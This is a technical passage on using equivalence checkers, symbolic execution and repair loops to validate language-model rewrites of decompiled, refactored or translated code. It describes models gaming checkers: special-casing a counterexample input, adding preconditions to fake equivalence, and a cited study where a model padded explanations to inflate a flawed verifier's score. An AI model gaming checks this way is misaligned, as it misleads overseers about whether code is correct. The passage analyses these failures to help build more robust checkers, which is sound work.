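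Reviewers are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for questions that need a person, such as whether users will ever supply the input in a counterexample, or whether a difference is a bug fix worth keeping.

The consequences of keeping the original code depend on the task. If a refactoring fails the check, the developer still has working code and loses only the improvement. If a clean-up of decompiled code fails, the analyst has to read the raw decompiler output. If a translation fails, part of the program stays in C, which may defeat the purpose of the project.

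When a rewrite is done in smaller steps, a developer can discard less of it after a failed check. Because DeGPT works in separate steps, for example, a developer can drop a faulty simplification and still get the comments and the new names.

### What to do with unresolved cases

Checks often end without a verdict. In *Revisiting Re-executability*, Hu, Wang and Leach (2026) describe SymDec, a system in which a language model repairs Ghidra's output and symbolic execution compares the recompiled result with the original binary. They tested it on 960 tasks, made by compiling each of 120 C functions for two kinds of processor at four optimisation levels. The final code passed all ten supplied tests in 97% of the tasks, but the symbolic comparison finished without finding a difference in 56.5%. In about 40%, the comparison covered only some of the paths, ran out of time or failed to reach a verdict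 for another reason.

Rejecting every unresolved case would therefore discard four in ten of these functions, most of which are probably correct. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a fault costs. Suppose a correct rewrite is worth b, a faulty one costs c, and a share p of the unresolved rewrites are faulty. Accepting them pays off only if

(1 − p) · b > p · c, or c / b < (1 − p) / p

If 5% of the rewrites that fail a check are actually faulty, accepting them all is worthwhile only if the harm from a faulty rewrite is at most 19 times the benefit of a correct one. If 30% are faulty, as with PASDA's "maybe equivalent" label, the limit drops to about 2.3 times. A bug in working software usually does far more harm than a tidier function does good, so rejecting these rewrites is the better policy for refactoring and optimisation.

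Unresolved rewrites are also likely to be faulty more often than the rest, because models tend to make more mistakes in the long, complicated functions on which solvers run out of time. Accepting unresolved rewrites also lets the model pass by writing code that is too complicated to analyse.

SymDec is more lenient. It withholds acceptance if it has confirmed a difference or found a counterexample it has not yet tested, but not if a partial comparison found no difference. That seems reasonable for code that an analyst will only read, provided the verdict appears next to the code, but it is too lenient for code that will replace a working program.

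Before giving up on unresolved cases, the developer can reduce their number by asking the model for a smaller edit that stays closer to the original, or by comparing only the lines that changed. Experience with Alive2 suggests that giving the checker more time is less promising.

### Returning a counterexample to the model

A counterexample gives the model more information than a bare report of failure. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that builds a list starting with its input and going up in steps of two. For the input 3, the correct result is [3, 5, 7], but the model's first version returned [3, 7, 9]. After the model received the failed test, it corrected the formula inside the loop.

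Tests can only provide such feedback when they fail. In one of SymDec's examples, a function rejects requests that extend past the end of a buffer. The rewrite adds the request's offset and length and compares the sum with the buffer's size. It passes every supplied test, including the boundary tests. But the sum is a 32-bit number, so an offset of 2³² − 1 and a length of 1 add up to 0, and the rewrite accepts a request that the original rejects. Symbolic execution finds this kind of input, and SymDec sends it to the model along with the results of both versions.

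Hu, Wang and Leach measured how much this feedback helps. They collected rewrites that compiled but failed at least one test, and gave the model a single attempt to repair each one. They gave it the failed tests in every attempt, and in some attempts also the results of fuzzing or symbolic execution.

| Feedback | Repaired code passes all ten tests | Repaired code differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
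| Failed tests only | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| Failed tests and fuzzing | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Failed tests and symbolic execution | 93.3% | 6.3% |

For the last column, a language model looked for inputs on which the versions might differ, and the researchers counted only differences that appeared when they ran the code. The pass rates in the middle column varied by about two percentage points across only three repetitions, so the gain there could partly be chance. The drop in remaining differences, from 11.3% to 6.3%, is more convincing.

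Raw solver output can be long, so shortening it helps. *FormalRTL* (2026), which uses a language model to write chip designs, reduces each counterexample to the faulty function and the mismatched signals. It reports that debugging with counterexamples is much more efficient than debugging with only a pass-or-fail result.

A model can also repair the counterexample instead of the error. Suppose the original subtracts 5 when `x > 100`, the rewrite does so when `x > 90`, and the checker returns x = 95 as a counterexample. The model could respond like this:

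```
def rewrite(x):
    if x == 95:
        return x
    if x > 90:
        return x - 5
    return x
```

The new version is correct for 95 but still wrong for the other nine whole numbers from 91 to 100. Wang and colleagues forbade such special cases in their repair instructions when they had a model generate equivalent programs for their experiments. They also forbade new preconditions, because a model could otherwise make its program "equivalent" by excluding the inputs on which it fails.

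Instructions alone are not enough, so the checker should repeat the whole comparison after every repair instead of retesting only the last counterexample. SymDec attaches each verdict to one exact version of the code, so the verdict no longer counts if the model changes anything. It allows at most three repairs.

### SmartHalo: a complete repair loop

Liao and colleagues combined a static analysis, a language model, two checks and a repair loop in SmartHalo. The system recovers three kinds of information that compilation removes from a smart contract: where each function begins and ends, what type each variable has, and what each *state variable* (a value stored permanently on the blockchain) is for. Liao and colleagues call this purpose the variable's *attribute* and distinguish assets, fees, limits, addresses, flags, routers and others.

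SmartHalo works in five steps:

1. Build a *dependency graph* of the decompiled code. Its nodes are variables and expressions. Its edges record how types depend on each other, which code reads or writes each state variable, and how control passes between statements.
2. Write a prompt for each function or variable, using only the relevant part of the graph.
3. Compare the symbolic summaries of the decompiled function and the model's version with the solver Z3.
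4. Check the types in the model's version against the type rules of Solidity.
5. Send any errors back to the model, up to three times.

In one example, the decompiler wrongly gave the keys of a lookup table the type `uint256`. To find the right type, SmartHalo starts at the table and follows the edges of the graph. The key comes from a variable `v0`, and `v0` comes from a function that returns the result of `keccak256`, which has type `bytes32`. SmartHalo turns each of these edges into a sentence and puts the sentences into the prompt in order, along with the relevant lines of code and a list of all the types that Solidity allows. The model then only has to follow the chain to conclude that the keys have type `bytes32`.

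The prompts do not prevent every mistake. Another example contains three variables that hold the parts of a digital signature, which Ethereum calls v, r and s. The model gave them fitting names but changed where their values come from:

| Decompiled variable | Depends on | Variable in the rewrite | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `v0` | `varg6` | `sigV` | `signaturesCount` |
| `v3` | `varg7` | `sigR` | `signaturesCount` |
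| `v9` | `varg8` | `sigS` | `signaturesCount` |

A reader who sees `sigV`, `sigR` and `sigS` in the new code has little reason to compare them with the old parameters. The solver can detect the error by finding an input on which the three parameters differ, as long as the signature affects an output. The two summaries then disagree, and SmartHalo returns the error to the model.

### SmartHalo's results and costs

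Liao and colleagues tested SmartHalo on 456 randomly chosen functions, using GPT-3.5 and the output of the decompiler Dedaub.

| | Decompiler alone | With SmartHalo |
|---|---|---|
| Function boundaries, precision | 68% | 88% |
| Function boundaries, recall | 50% | 81% |
| Variable types, precision | 62% | 92% |
| Variable types, recall | 42% | 84% |
| Attributes, precision | none recovered | 68% |
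| Attributes, recall | none recovered | 91% |
| Output that compiles | 0% | 60% |

These large improvements help with security analysis. The vulnerability scanner Mythril found 13 of 50 known integer overflows in decompiled contracts without SmartHalo and 32 with it, because Mythril needs a number's type to detect an overflow. SmartHalo did less well on a second set of 50 complicated contracts with about 900 functions, where type precision rose from 77% to 94% but function boundary precision rose only from 70% to 72%.

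On average, SmartHalo took 24 seconds per function:

| Step | Seconds | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency graph | 1.9 | none |
| First answer from the model | 9.0 | $0.00065 |
| Checks and repairs | 13.1 | $0.00071 |

These prices are for GPT-4o mini. A typical contract has about 34 functions, so processing one takes nearly 14 minutes and costs less than five cents. Checking and repairing take more than half that time, but the total is small compared with the hours an analyst may spend on a contract.

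### Why passing the checks does not mean that the code is right

After three rounds of repair, no function had any errors left that SmartHalo's checks could detect, but 67 function boundaries, 113 types and 350 attributes in the final output were wrong.

Wrong boundaries pass because they do not change behaviour. When a contract inherits a function, the compiler may copy its code into the function that uses it, and the model has to guess where the copied part starts and ends. Suppose the decompiled function runs the statements A, B and C. The model could move B and C into a separate function, or A and B:

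```
handle() { A; B; C; }                        // decompiled
handle() { A; helper(); }  helper() { B; C; }   // possible rewrite
handle() { helper(); C; }  helper() { A; B; }   // possible rewrite
```

All three versions run A, B and C in the same order, so a correct equivalence check accepts both rewrites, even though at most one of them matches the source code.

Type rules can rule out types that contradict the code, but several types may remain. For example, if a function receives a value and only stores it, the value could be a `uint256` or a `bytes32`, and the rules can't determine which one the programmer wrote.

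No rules constrain attributes. Calling a state variable a "fee" when it is a "limit" changes neither the behaviour nor the types, so neither check can catch the mistake. This is why attributes have by far the most errors. About a third of those GPT-3.5 assigned were wrong, and an analyst who relies on them may misunderstand the contract.

Liao and colleagues blame most of the failures that involve low-level calls on false information from the decompiler, whose output is also the reference for the equivalence check. SmartHalo's parser works without a compiler and the loop does not require the code to compile, so 40% of the final code does not. Adding a compiler to the loop would be easy, but it would also flag functions that fail only because they lack declarations from elsewhere in the contract.

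It is also unclear how SmartHalo handled comparisons that Z3 could not finish. Liao and colleagues write that methods from ARDiff eliminated most of these failures, but they do not report how many remained. Since every function converged, SmartHalo may have treated the unfinished comparisons as passes.

The choice of model matters a great deal, even with the same checks. The table gives precision, then recall:

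| Model | Function boundaries | Variable types | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88% / 81% | 92% / 84% | 68% / 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% / 87% | 90% / 89% | 81% / 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 96% / 87% | 86% / 56% | 71% / 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% / 92% | 82% / 71% | 84% / 86% |
| Llama 3, small version | 66% / 55% | 62% / 49% | 62% / 60% |

The small Llama model's types were no more precise than the decompiler's. DeepSeek-R1 produced 397 wrong boundaries and Qwen produced 25. If the checks could detect these errors, the models' results would be much closer together. All five models date from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably do better, but the checks would still miss the errors that remain.

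Nobody knows how much the checks contributed to SmartHalo's results. Liao and colleagues compared the complete system with GPT-3.5 alone, which had neither the prompts from the dependency graph nor the checks. GPT-3.5 identified only 23% of the variable types, partly because it deleted state variables, while the complete system identified 84%. Most of that gain could have come from the prompts, and only a run with the prompts but without the checks would show whether it did.

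### Falling back to another version

When a rewrite fails, a system can offer another version instead of repairing it. In CoDe-R, Zhang and Li have a small model clean up each decompiled function twice, once using only the decompiled code and once also using another language model's short description of what the function does. The description helps the model identify the function's purpose, but a wrong description misleads it.

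CoDe-R compiles both versions and measures how similar the resulting assembly is to that of the original binary. It chooses the version without the description only if that version compiles and the other either fails to compile or is less similar to the original. Otherwise it chooses the version with the description.

| | Compiles | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Without the description | 89.5% | 47.7% |
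| With the description | 84.0% | 48.3% |
| CoDe-R's choice | 90.7% | 50.0% |

The test set has 164 programs, each compiled at four optimisation levels, so the last step from 48.3% to 50% is 11 more correct results out of 656. At one of the four levels, CoDe-R's choice did slightly worse than either version alone.

Similarity is a weak substitute for an equivalence check. Replacing `>` with `>=` may change only one processor instruction and hardly affect the score, while a correct version with a differently organised loop can score much lower. CoDe-R also cannot reject both versions, so if neither compiles, it still returns the one without the description.

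The safest fallback is the code that the model started from. If a model breaks a function that Ghidra had decompiled correctly and the check detects the error, the system can return Ghidra's version. Zou and colleagues give an idea of how often this would apply. For each of 725 functions that Ghidra had decompiled accurately, they scored Ghidra's version and a model's outputs before and after special training. Ghidra's version scored best for 29 to 34% of the functions, depending on the model.

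### Training a model with the checker's verdicts

The special training in that comparison is the subject of D-LiFT, which uses a checker's verdicts to teach the model instead of only filtering its output. During training, the model writes three versions of each decompiled function, and the checker gives each a score:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| The code does not compile | −3 |
| It compiles, but return values differ from the binary's | −2 |
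| Return values match, but the number of calls to outside functions differs | −1.5 |
| Both match | between −1 and 1, depending on readability |

Training makes versions that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the three versions score −3, −2 and 0.6, the average is about −1.5, so the model learns to write code like the third version. Readable code with an error always scores lower than correct code that is hard to read.

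The untrained models made many errors. Zou and colleagues asked them to make 1,025 accurately decompiled functions more readable:

| Model | No longer compiles | Behaves differently | Total broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23% | 11% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 36% | 9% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 18% | 54% |
| LLM4Decompile 1.3B | 87% | 7% | 93% |

These are very small models from 2023 and 2024, and large current models break far fewer functions. Still, after training on just 300 functions, the first three models improved on Ghidra's output for 55% more functions than before. Across these models, training removed 339 compilation errors and introduced 56. It also removed 73 changes in behaviour and introduced 13.

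Training hardly helped with the 548 functions that Ghidra had decompiled wrongly. The best of six model outputs, three from before training and three from after, scored higher than Ghidra's version for only 44 of them. Zou and colleagues examined 25 of these. In each, Ghidra had declared a variable with a placeholder type that does not compile, and the model had replaced it with an array. The code then compiled and scored higher, although in some cases the edit had subtly changed its behaviour.

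Graded scores have the weakness that they can rank a wrong result above a compilation error. Code that compiles but returns a wrong value scores −2, while code that does not compile scores −3. For users, the compilation error is often preferable because it is impossible to miss. AutoDecompiler has a similar scale, with −1 for code that does not compile, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for a wrong result and 1 for passing all the tests. Such scales help a struggling model improve by scoring partial progress, but a system that delivers code to users should treat every negative score as a failure.

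AutoDecompiler's training also covers the repair loop. The model gets up to three attempts at each function and loses points if a revision is worse than its best earlier attempt, which discourages it from breaking code that already worked. With 6.7 billion parameters, it produced code that passed the tests for 79% of decompiled functions, compared with 66% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4 without a repair loop. DeepSeek-V4 reached 77% when it worked as an agent that could run code, so most of AutoDecompiler's advantage may come from being able to try again.

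### Learning what the checker overlooks

D-LiFT's checker ignores several kinds of error. It counts calls to outside functions but does not look at their arguments, because compilation removes the information needed to recover them reliably. A rewrite that swaps the sender and the recipient of a payment would get the same score as a correct one. The checker also assumes that every outside function returns zero:

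```
if (open_device(path) != 0)
    return -1;
```

With that assumption, symbolic execution never reaches the second line, so the model can delete it or return another number without losing points.

The largest gap is in functions that only write to memory. One of Zou and colleagues' examples copies 16 bytes from one address to another, returns nothing and calls no other function. Judging by the published scoring rules, an empty function would be very easy to read and would pass both behaviour checks.

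There is no evidence that D-LiFT's models learned to exploit these gaps. But Zou and colleagues measured the gains with the same checker they used for training, so a model that had learned to exploit it would also have shown gains. They also read 50 functions that had got worse after training, and 14 had instructions missing.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate such exploitation in a task where the truth is known. They trained a small model to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so every explanation had a true score. During training, however, they scored the model with a flawed checker that rewarded it for citing enough facts to settle the decision and did not penalise irrelevant ones.

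The model learned to cite almost everything. In one explanation, it named eight facts although only three mattered. By the end of training, the flawed checker gave the model an average score of 0.94, while its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. When the researchers trained the same model with the true score, that score rose to 0.87. The harm appeared in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, though its size varied a lot.

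Explaining decisions is a different task from rewriting code, but training should have the same effect on both. It makes whatever scores well more common, including errors that the checker cannot detect. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, says that training shifts the output towards cases where the checker is wrong. Correcting the checker once is not enough, according to the survey, because the next round of training shifts the output again. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in a model trained to write programs with proofs. The model's score kept rising, but part of the rise may have come from changing what the checker had to prove.

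Retrying can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a function is too hard for the model, so that all its versions are wrong, and the checker misses 5% of such errors. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the system accepts a wrong version is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

after n attempts. This is 5% for one attempt, 19% for four and 64% for twenty. Feedback may increase the risk, because it tells the model which errors the checker detects. A limit of three repairs therefore protects against false acceptances as well as saving money.

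Developers can look for gaps in a checker before they use it for training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave their checkers pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew, and counted how often each checker scored the worse one higher. The flawed checker did so for 21% of the pairs. A checker that checked only the final decision did no better than chance. For rewritten code, each pair could be a correct rewrite and a copy with a deliberate error, such as swapped arguments, a missing write to memory or a deleted error branch. If the checker gives both versions the same score, training with it will not teach the model to avoid that error.

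It also helps to keep one check out of the repair loop. If the model receives feedback from symbolic execution, for example, a fuzzer with fresh inputs can test the final version, and its results should never go back to the model. If a rewrite passes symbolic execution but fails fuzzing, the developer should hand it to a person or fall back to the original code. Returning it to the model would make the fuzzer another source of feedback, and the developer would need a new independent check.

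## Measuring how much a checker reduces errors

The share of faulty rewrites that get past a checker depends on three quantities:

- b is the share of all rewrites that are bad, meaning that they change behaviour, before any check.
- r is the share of bad rewrites that the checker rejects.
- f is the share of good rewrites that the checker wrongly rejects.

Bad rewrites that pass make up b(1 − r) of the total, and good ones that pass make up (1 − b)(1 − f). The checker accepts both groups, so the share of bad rewrites among the accepted ones is

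b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The table applies this formula to 10,000 rewrites and a checker with r = 85% and f = 15%:

| | b = 30% | b = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rewrites, rejected | 2,550 | 425 |
| Bad rewrites, accepted | 450 | 75 |
| Good rewrites, rejected | 1,050 | 1,425 |
| Good rewrites, accepted | 5,950 | 8,075 |
| Share of rewrites accepted | 64% | 81.5% |
| Share of accepted rewrites that are bad | 7.0% | 0.9% |
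| Share of rejected rewrites that were good | 29% | 77% |

If b is 30%, which is close to what Dristi and Dwyer measured for older models, the checker lowers the share of bad rewrites from 30% to 7.0% but discards 1,050 good ones.

The same relationship is simpler when written as odds, the number of bad rewrites for each good one. The checker multiplies the odds by (1 − r) / (1 − f), whatever b is. Here that factor is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. If r equals f, the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many rewrites the checker rejects.

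A study therefore has to report both r and f. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), language models judged translations of English text into logical formulas. A Mistral model accepted 97.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% of the wrong ones. With b = 30%, a judge with those rates would lower the share of bad output only to 29.4%.

### What changes as models improve

When the model makes fewer mistakes, there are fewer bad rewrites to catch and more good ones to reject wrongly. At b = 5%, the checker in the table discards more than three good rewrites for every bad one it stops. At b = 1%, 95% of its rejections would be wrong, so a repair loop would mostly send correct code back to the model to be fixed.

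The remedy is to lower f, the share of good rewrites that the checker rejects. If f were 1% instead of 15%, only 18% of the rejected rewrites would be good when 5% of all rewrites are bad (b = 5%). Running both versions of the code on each counterexample helps to lower f. Rejecting cases that the checker can't resolve raises it, and as models improve, more of the rewrites rejected under that policy will be good.

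The value of r can also fall. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that wrong answers from more capable models passed the tests more often on three collections of programming problems. A likely reason is that, as models improve, the obvious mistakes disappear first. If r dropped to 50% while b fell to 5%, 3.0% of the accepted rewrites would be bad instead of 0.9%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that sampling until an answer passes cannot lower the checker's chance of accepting a wrong one. Iyengar's formula gives the resulting maximum share of correct rewrites, which is one minus the formula above. With b = 30%, at most 93% of the final rewrites are correct, no matter how many attempts the model gets.

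Accepted versions are much less likely to be correct when the function is hard for the model. If the model gets a function wrong nine times out of ten, 61% of the versions that the same checker accepts are wrong.

### An experiment that isolates the checker

A system can also improve because its model improved. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to optimise LLVM code using verdicts from Alive2. The model produced new code that Alive2 could verify less than 20% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. The system keeps the original code whenever Alive2 finds no proof, so the checker's role stayed the same while b fell.

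To measure what a checker contributes, a researcher has to hold everything else constant:

1. Choose the functions, the model and the prompts. Generate the rewrites once and save them.
2. Run the checker on every saved rewrite and record the verdict, with *unresolved* as a separate category.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the verdicts decide which rewrites are bad, using a method that the checker doesn't use, such as long fuzzing runs followed by human review.
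4. Calculate b, r and f, and compare the share of bad rewrites in the whole set with the share among the accepted ones.

The error rate with the checker off is measured on the whole set of rewrites, and the rate with it on is measured on the accepted rewrites from that set, so luck in generating the rewrites cannot explain the difference. Reviewers need to examine both accepted and rejected rewrites. If there are too many, they can review a random sample of each group and weight the results by group size. DeGPT's 84% accuracy and 85% recall, for example, come from 80 verdicts in which rejections were over-represented.

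A repair loop also needs to be compared with a run in which the model gets the same number of attempts but no information from the checker. Otherwise the gain may come from the extra attempts. The prompts also have to stay the same, and SmartHalo's evaluation lacks a comparison that keeps them unchanged.

### Studies that come close

No study of rewrites appears to report b, r and f from such an experiment. The closest work on translation is *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026). Its system, Aqueduct, uses agents to translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The agents compare each translation with the original on generated inputs and repair the differences. Ye and colleagues translated 40 programs, switched off one component at a time, and scored the results with 18,642 tests that no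 agent had seen.

| Version of the system | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 87.7% |
| Only one round of repair | 79.2% |
| No measurement of which code the tests reach | 77.9% |
| No planted faults to expose weak tests | 77.6% |
| One translation strategy instead of three | 73.0% |
| A single agent without the system | 68.2% |

Weaker checking reduced behaviour preservation by about ten percentage points, slightly more than limiting repair to one round did. This is good evidence that the quality of the comparison matters, but it doesn't show how many faulty translations the system accepted.

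*Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) tests a system that looks for bugs in software that produces proofs about blockchain computations. The system detected 87 of 95 bugs with the solver Z3, and 45 when a language model made the final judgment alone. The difference is large, but the system was tested on finding bugs rather than comparing two versions of a program, and detection rates don't count false alarms.

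Other researchers look for errors among rewrites that a checker has accepted. This measures the result of the formula directly, but doesn't show r or f. The worst results come from GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors that language models rewrite to run faster. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) examined 2,638 kernels that one system's own tests had accepted as replacements for parts of the AI library PyTorch. They found that 62.1% broke at least one requirement, and 39.5% failed in a way that rounding could not explain.

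Part of that gap comes from how a violation is defined. Shah and Shrestha count one if PyTorch passes on an invalid number and the kernel returns an ordinary one, even if someone might prefer the kernel's behaviour. *KernelAudit* (2026) tested six verifiers and found that 56% to 71% of the kernels they accepted failed its requirements. Estimates based on human judgments were lower, at 44% to 52%, but still far above the 7% in the worked example.

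*More with Less* (2026) warns that a translated scientific program can compile and exit normally while leaving computations incomplete or producing wrong numbers. The paper adds a stricter check by a language model after translation to look for such cases.

There is less evidence about correct rewrites that fail the check. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) examined 6,164 translations between five languages and found that test set-ups often rejected correct translations because of missing compiler flags, wrong linker commands or unrealistic time limits. Fixing these problems lowers f without letting more errors through.

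To interpret a published error rate, the reader also needs to know its denominator. Ye and colleagues cite a "false-acceptance rate" of 33.8% for T-LLM, which combines a bounded check with a language model's judgment. If this is the share of bad rewrites that pass, then with b = 30% and f = 15%, about 15% of the accepted rewrites would be bad. If it is the share of accepted rewrites that are bad, that figure is 33.8%, more than twice as high.

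### CodeScene's figures

CodeScene sells a tool that filters refactorings by language models. *Refactoring vs Refuctoring* (Tornhill, Borg and Mones, 2024) reports the company's own evaluation on more than 100,000 problems in JavaScript and TypeScript code. The best model, Google's PaLM 2, produced working refactorings in 37% of its attempts and broke the code in the rest. After filtering, 98% of the remaining refactorings improved the code and preserved its behaviour. These models are long out of date, so the 37% describes early 2024 at best.

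The report also uses 98% for a different quantity, the share of incorrect refactorings that the filter rejects. The two figures cannot both be exact for the same attempts. With b = 63% and r = 98%, at most 96.7% of the accepted refactorings could be good, even if the filter never rejected a good one. For 98% of them to be good, the filter would have to reject at least 98.8% of the bad ones. The standard for correctness was the code's existing tests, which miss some behaviour changes, so the true share of good refactorings is probably lower than reported.

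Tornhill, Hagatulah and colleagues (2025) give a scholarly account in *ACE*, but it is not independent. They work at CodeScene and Lund University, and they take the 37% and 98% figures from the earlier report. They add that the filter lowers recall from 100% to 52%, so the tool can confidently fix just over half of the problems it detects.

CodeScene's filter first rejects or marks down code that triggers new warnings or lowers a quality score. It then compares the two versions of the code using patterns learned from hundreds of thousands of refactorings. CodeScene keeps the details secret. The comparison does not formally prove that the versions are equivalent, and CodeScene states in its documentation that it does not try to prove equivalence in general.

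### Passes that prove nothing

A formal proof can be valid and still establish nothing about the rewrite if its assumptions contradict each other. In the solver's formula P ∧ ¬(s ⇔ s′), P is the condition that the input is permitted. Suppose one rule in P requires x > 100, because the function handles large orders, and another requires x ≤ 99, because the input field has two digits. No x satisfies both, so the formula has no solution, and the checker would report that any two programs are equivalent.

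Tolmach and Klaus give an example from mathematics. A model had to translate the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

Such mistakes also occur in real projects. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a published theorem whose assumptions contradicted each other, although its translation back into ordinary language had seemed faithful. The problem predates language models. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites experience at IBM, where typically 20% of the formulas in a first round of hardware verification were trivially true.

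A developer can detect contradictory assumptions by checking whether the solver can find any input that satisfies P alone. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) uses a similar check for hardware designs, and counts a proof only if the design can reach the situation the proof describes. The system in *Beyond LLM Judge* instead replaces a theorem's conclusion with an unrelated one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion.

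P can also be too narrow without being contradictory. If it permits only empty lists, two versions of a loop may give the same result because neither loop body ever runs. Checking whether P permits inputs recorded from real use would expose this.

### How far "Verified but Vacuous" applies

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured a related problem in newly written code. They used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, in which an `ensures` clause states what a function must achieve. Here is a function that should return the largest number in a list:

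```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts it, because 0 is not negative. For the list [5, 3, 7] the function returns 0 instead of 7.

The researchers reproduced an existing system with Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, 3.4% had one that didn't refer to a separately defined specification, and only 1.9% had one that did. This last share was only slightly higher on two harder sets of problems, at 2.7% and 2.3%.

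Some of that 98% of proofs may still be useful, because an `ensures` clause can state a requirement directly, without referring to a definition elsewhere. Vempaty and colleagues also stress that the system's prompt contained an example without any `ensures` clause, which the model followed. Without that clause, Dafny still proves that the code terminates and doesn't read outside an array, but not that the answer is right.

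They then tested their own system, which rejects every program without the reference. Of the fully verified Rust programs it produced, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. An overly weak specification is a plausible cause, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also contribute.

These percentages do not apply to equivalence checks, which use the original program as the specification. Trivet, for instance, generates its theorem with an ordinary program, so the model cannot leave it out or weaken it. Ye and colleagues insert each proof into a fresh copy of the code, which prevents an agent from changing the original to match its rewrite. But people or tools must still choose the permitted inputs, the outputs to compare and the description of each programming language, and a mistake in any of these can mean that a proof establishes almost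 nothing.

*IRONPROOF* shows how often this can happen. It tested a language model's translations from COBOL, and also proved the equivalence of 606 translations produced by its own fixed rules. Of those 606 programs, 540 take no input, so each proof covers a single run. Another 37 read input that the checker does not model, so their proofs also cover only one run each. Only 14 proofs cover more than one value of an input that affects a proved result.

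The system's author, who has a financial interest in it, tested an earlier version by running the programs in a real COBOL system. Of the 49 programs that had proofs and could run from start to finish, 24 gave different results, mainly because COBOL shortens a number to fit its field, while the checker treated numbers as having unlimited precision.

### Planting known errors

Deliberate errors are useful for testing any checker, including one that isn't used for training. The developer makes one harmful change to a correct rewrite, finds a permitted input that exposes the change, and checks whether the checker rejects the changed code. The changes should cover all the usual kinds of error, from altered conditions to deleted state. The test should also include harmless edits, which provide an estimate of f.

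Planting errors also exposes empty passes, because a checker whose assumptions contradict each other will accept those errors too. IRONPROOF's current version found no counterexample in any of the 782 programs it tried to check, which could mean that its translations are excellent or that the check cannot fail. Its earlier counterexamples to 38 translations by a language model rule out the second explanation.

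Each planted error needs an input that exposes it, because some changes have no effect. *Verify the Verifier* also excludes changes to behaviour that the specification leaves open. The equivalent rule for rewrites is to count an error only if it changes an observable result on a permitted input.

Ye and colleagues finalised their tests before planting faults in the original programs, so they could not tailor the tests to the faults. Aqueduct's generated tests caught 28 of 36 faults (78%), while the hidden tests caught 17. In a larger set of 190 faults, the generated tests caught only 101 (53%), so the smaller set alone would have made them look much more effective. Tests that check only a program's final output miss many faults deep inside it.

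A checker's misses are often more useful than its score. *KernelAudit* caught 10 of 12 planted changes in behaviour and rejected none of four correct kernels. One of the changes it missed reused an old cached result, and the other specialised the kernel to particular input shapes. Both misses suggest further tests, such as calling the kernel twice with different data.

A perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If a checker rejects all of 36 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. If it rejects all of 300, the limit is 1%. Planted errors may also be easier to detect than the mistakes models actually make, so it helps if the test set also includes every real error the checker once missed.

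### What a pass does not cover

Even a sound proof of equivalence covers only observable behaviour. It does not detect misleading names, like SmartHalo's wrong attributes, or false comments, such as one stating that a function returns 0 for missing data when it stops with an error. The next person to edit the code may rely on these names and comments.

A proof does not show that an optimisation is faster either. Ye and colleagues had agents speed up functions in 17 of the translated applications. Timed alone, all 92 proved rewrites were faster, by an average factor of 1.86, but the applications became only 1.12 times as fast, and in 4 of 51 scenarios they did not get faster. Timing is also noisy, and an experiment they cite found an average "speedup" of 1.12 between pairs of identical programs. Developers should therefore time both versions repeatedly, in alternating order.

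In security code, the running time itself can be a secret. These two functions compare a password code with the correct one, and both codes always have the same length:

```
def same(a, b):            # original
    diff = 0
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        diff |= x ^ y
    return diff == 0

def same(a, b):            # rewrite
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        if x != y:
            return False
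    return True
```

The original and the rewrite always return the same answer, and the rewrite is usually faster because it stops at the first wrong byte. But this lets an attacker who measures the running time work out the secret code one byte at a time. The original prevents this by always going through every byte. A checker would have to treat running time as an observable result to reject the rewrite.

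Finally, a faithful rewrite keeps the errors of the original. In one of IRONPROOF's examples, a COBOL program computes a sum of 105 and stores it in a two-digit field, which keeps only 05. The solver found a possible overflow of this kind in 167 of 754 programs (22%). That is an upper limit, because the solver allowed any input, including ones that may never occur in practice. A two-digit counter, for example, is harmless if it never counts past 99. A translation that also stores 05 is equivalent to the original, so someone has to look for such errors separately.
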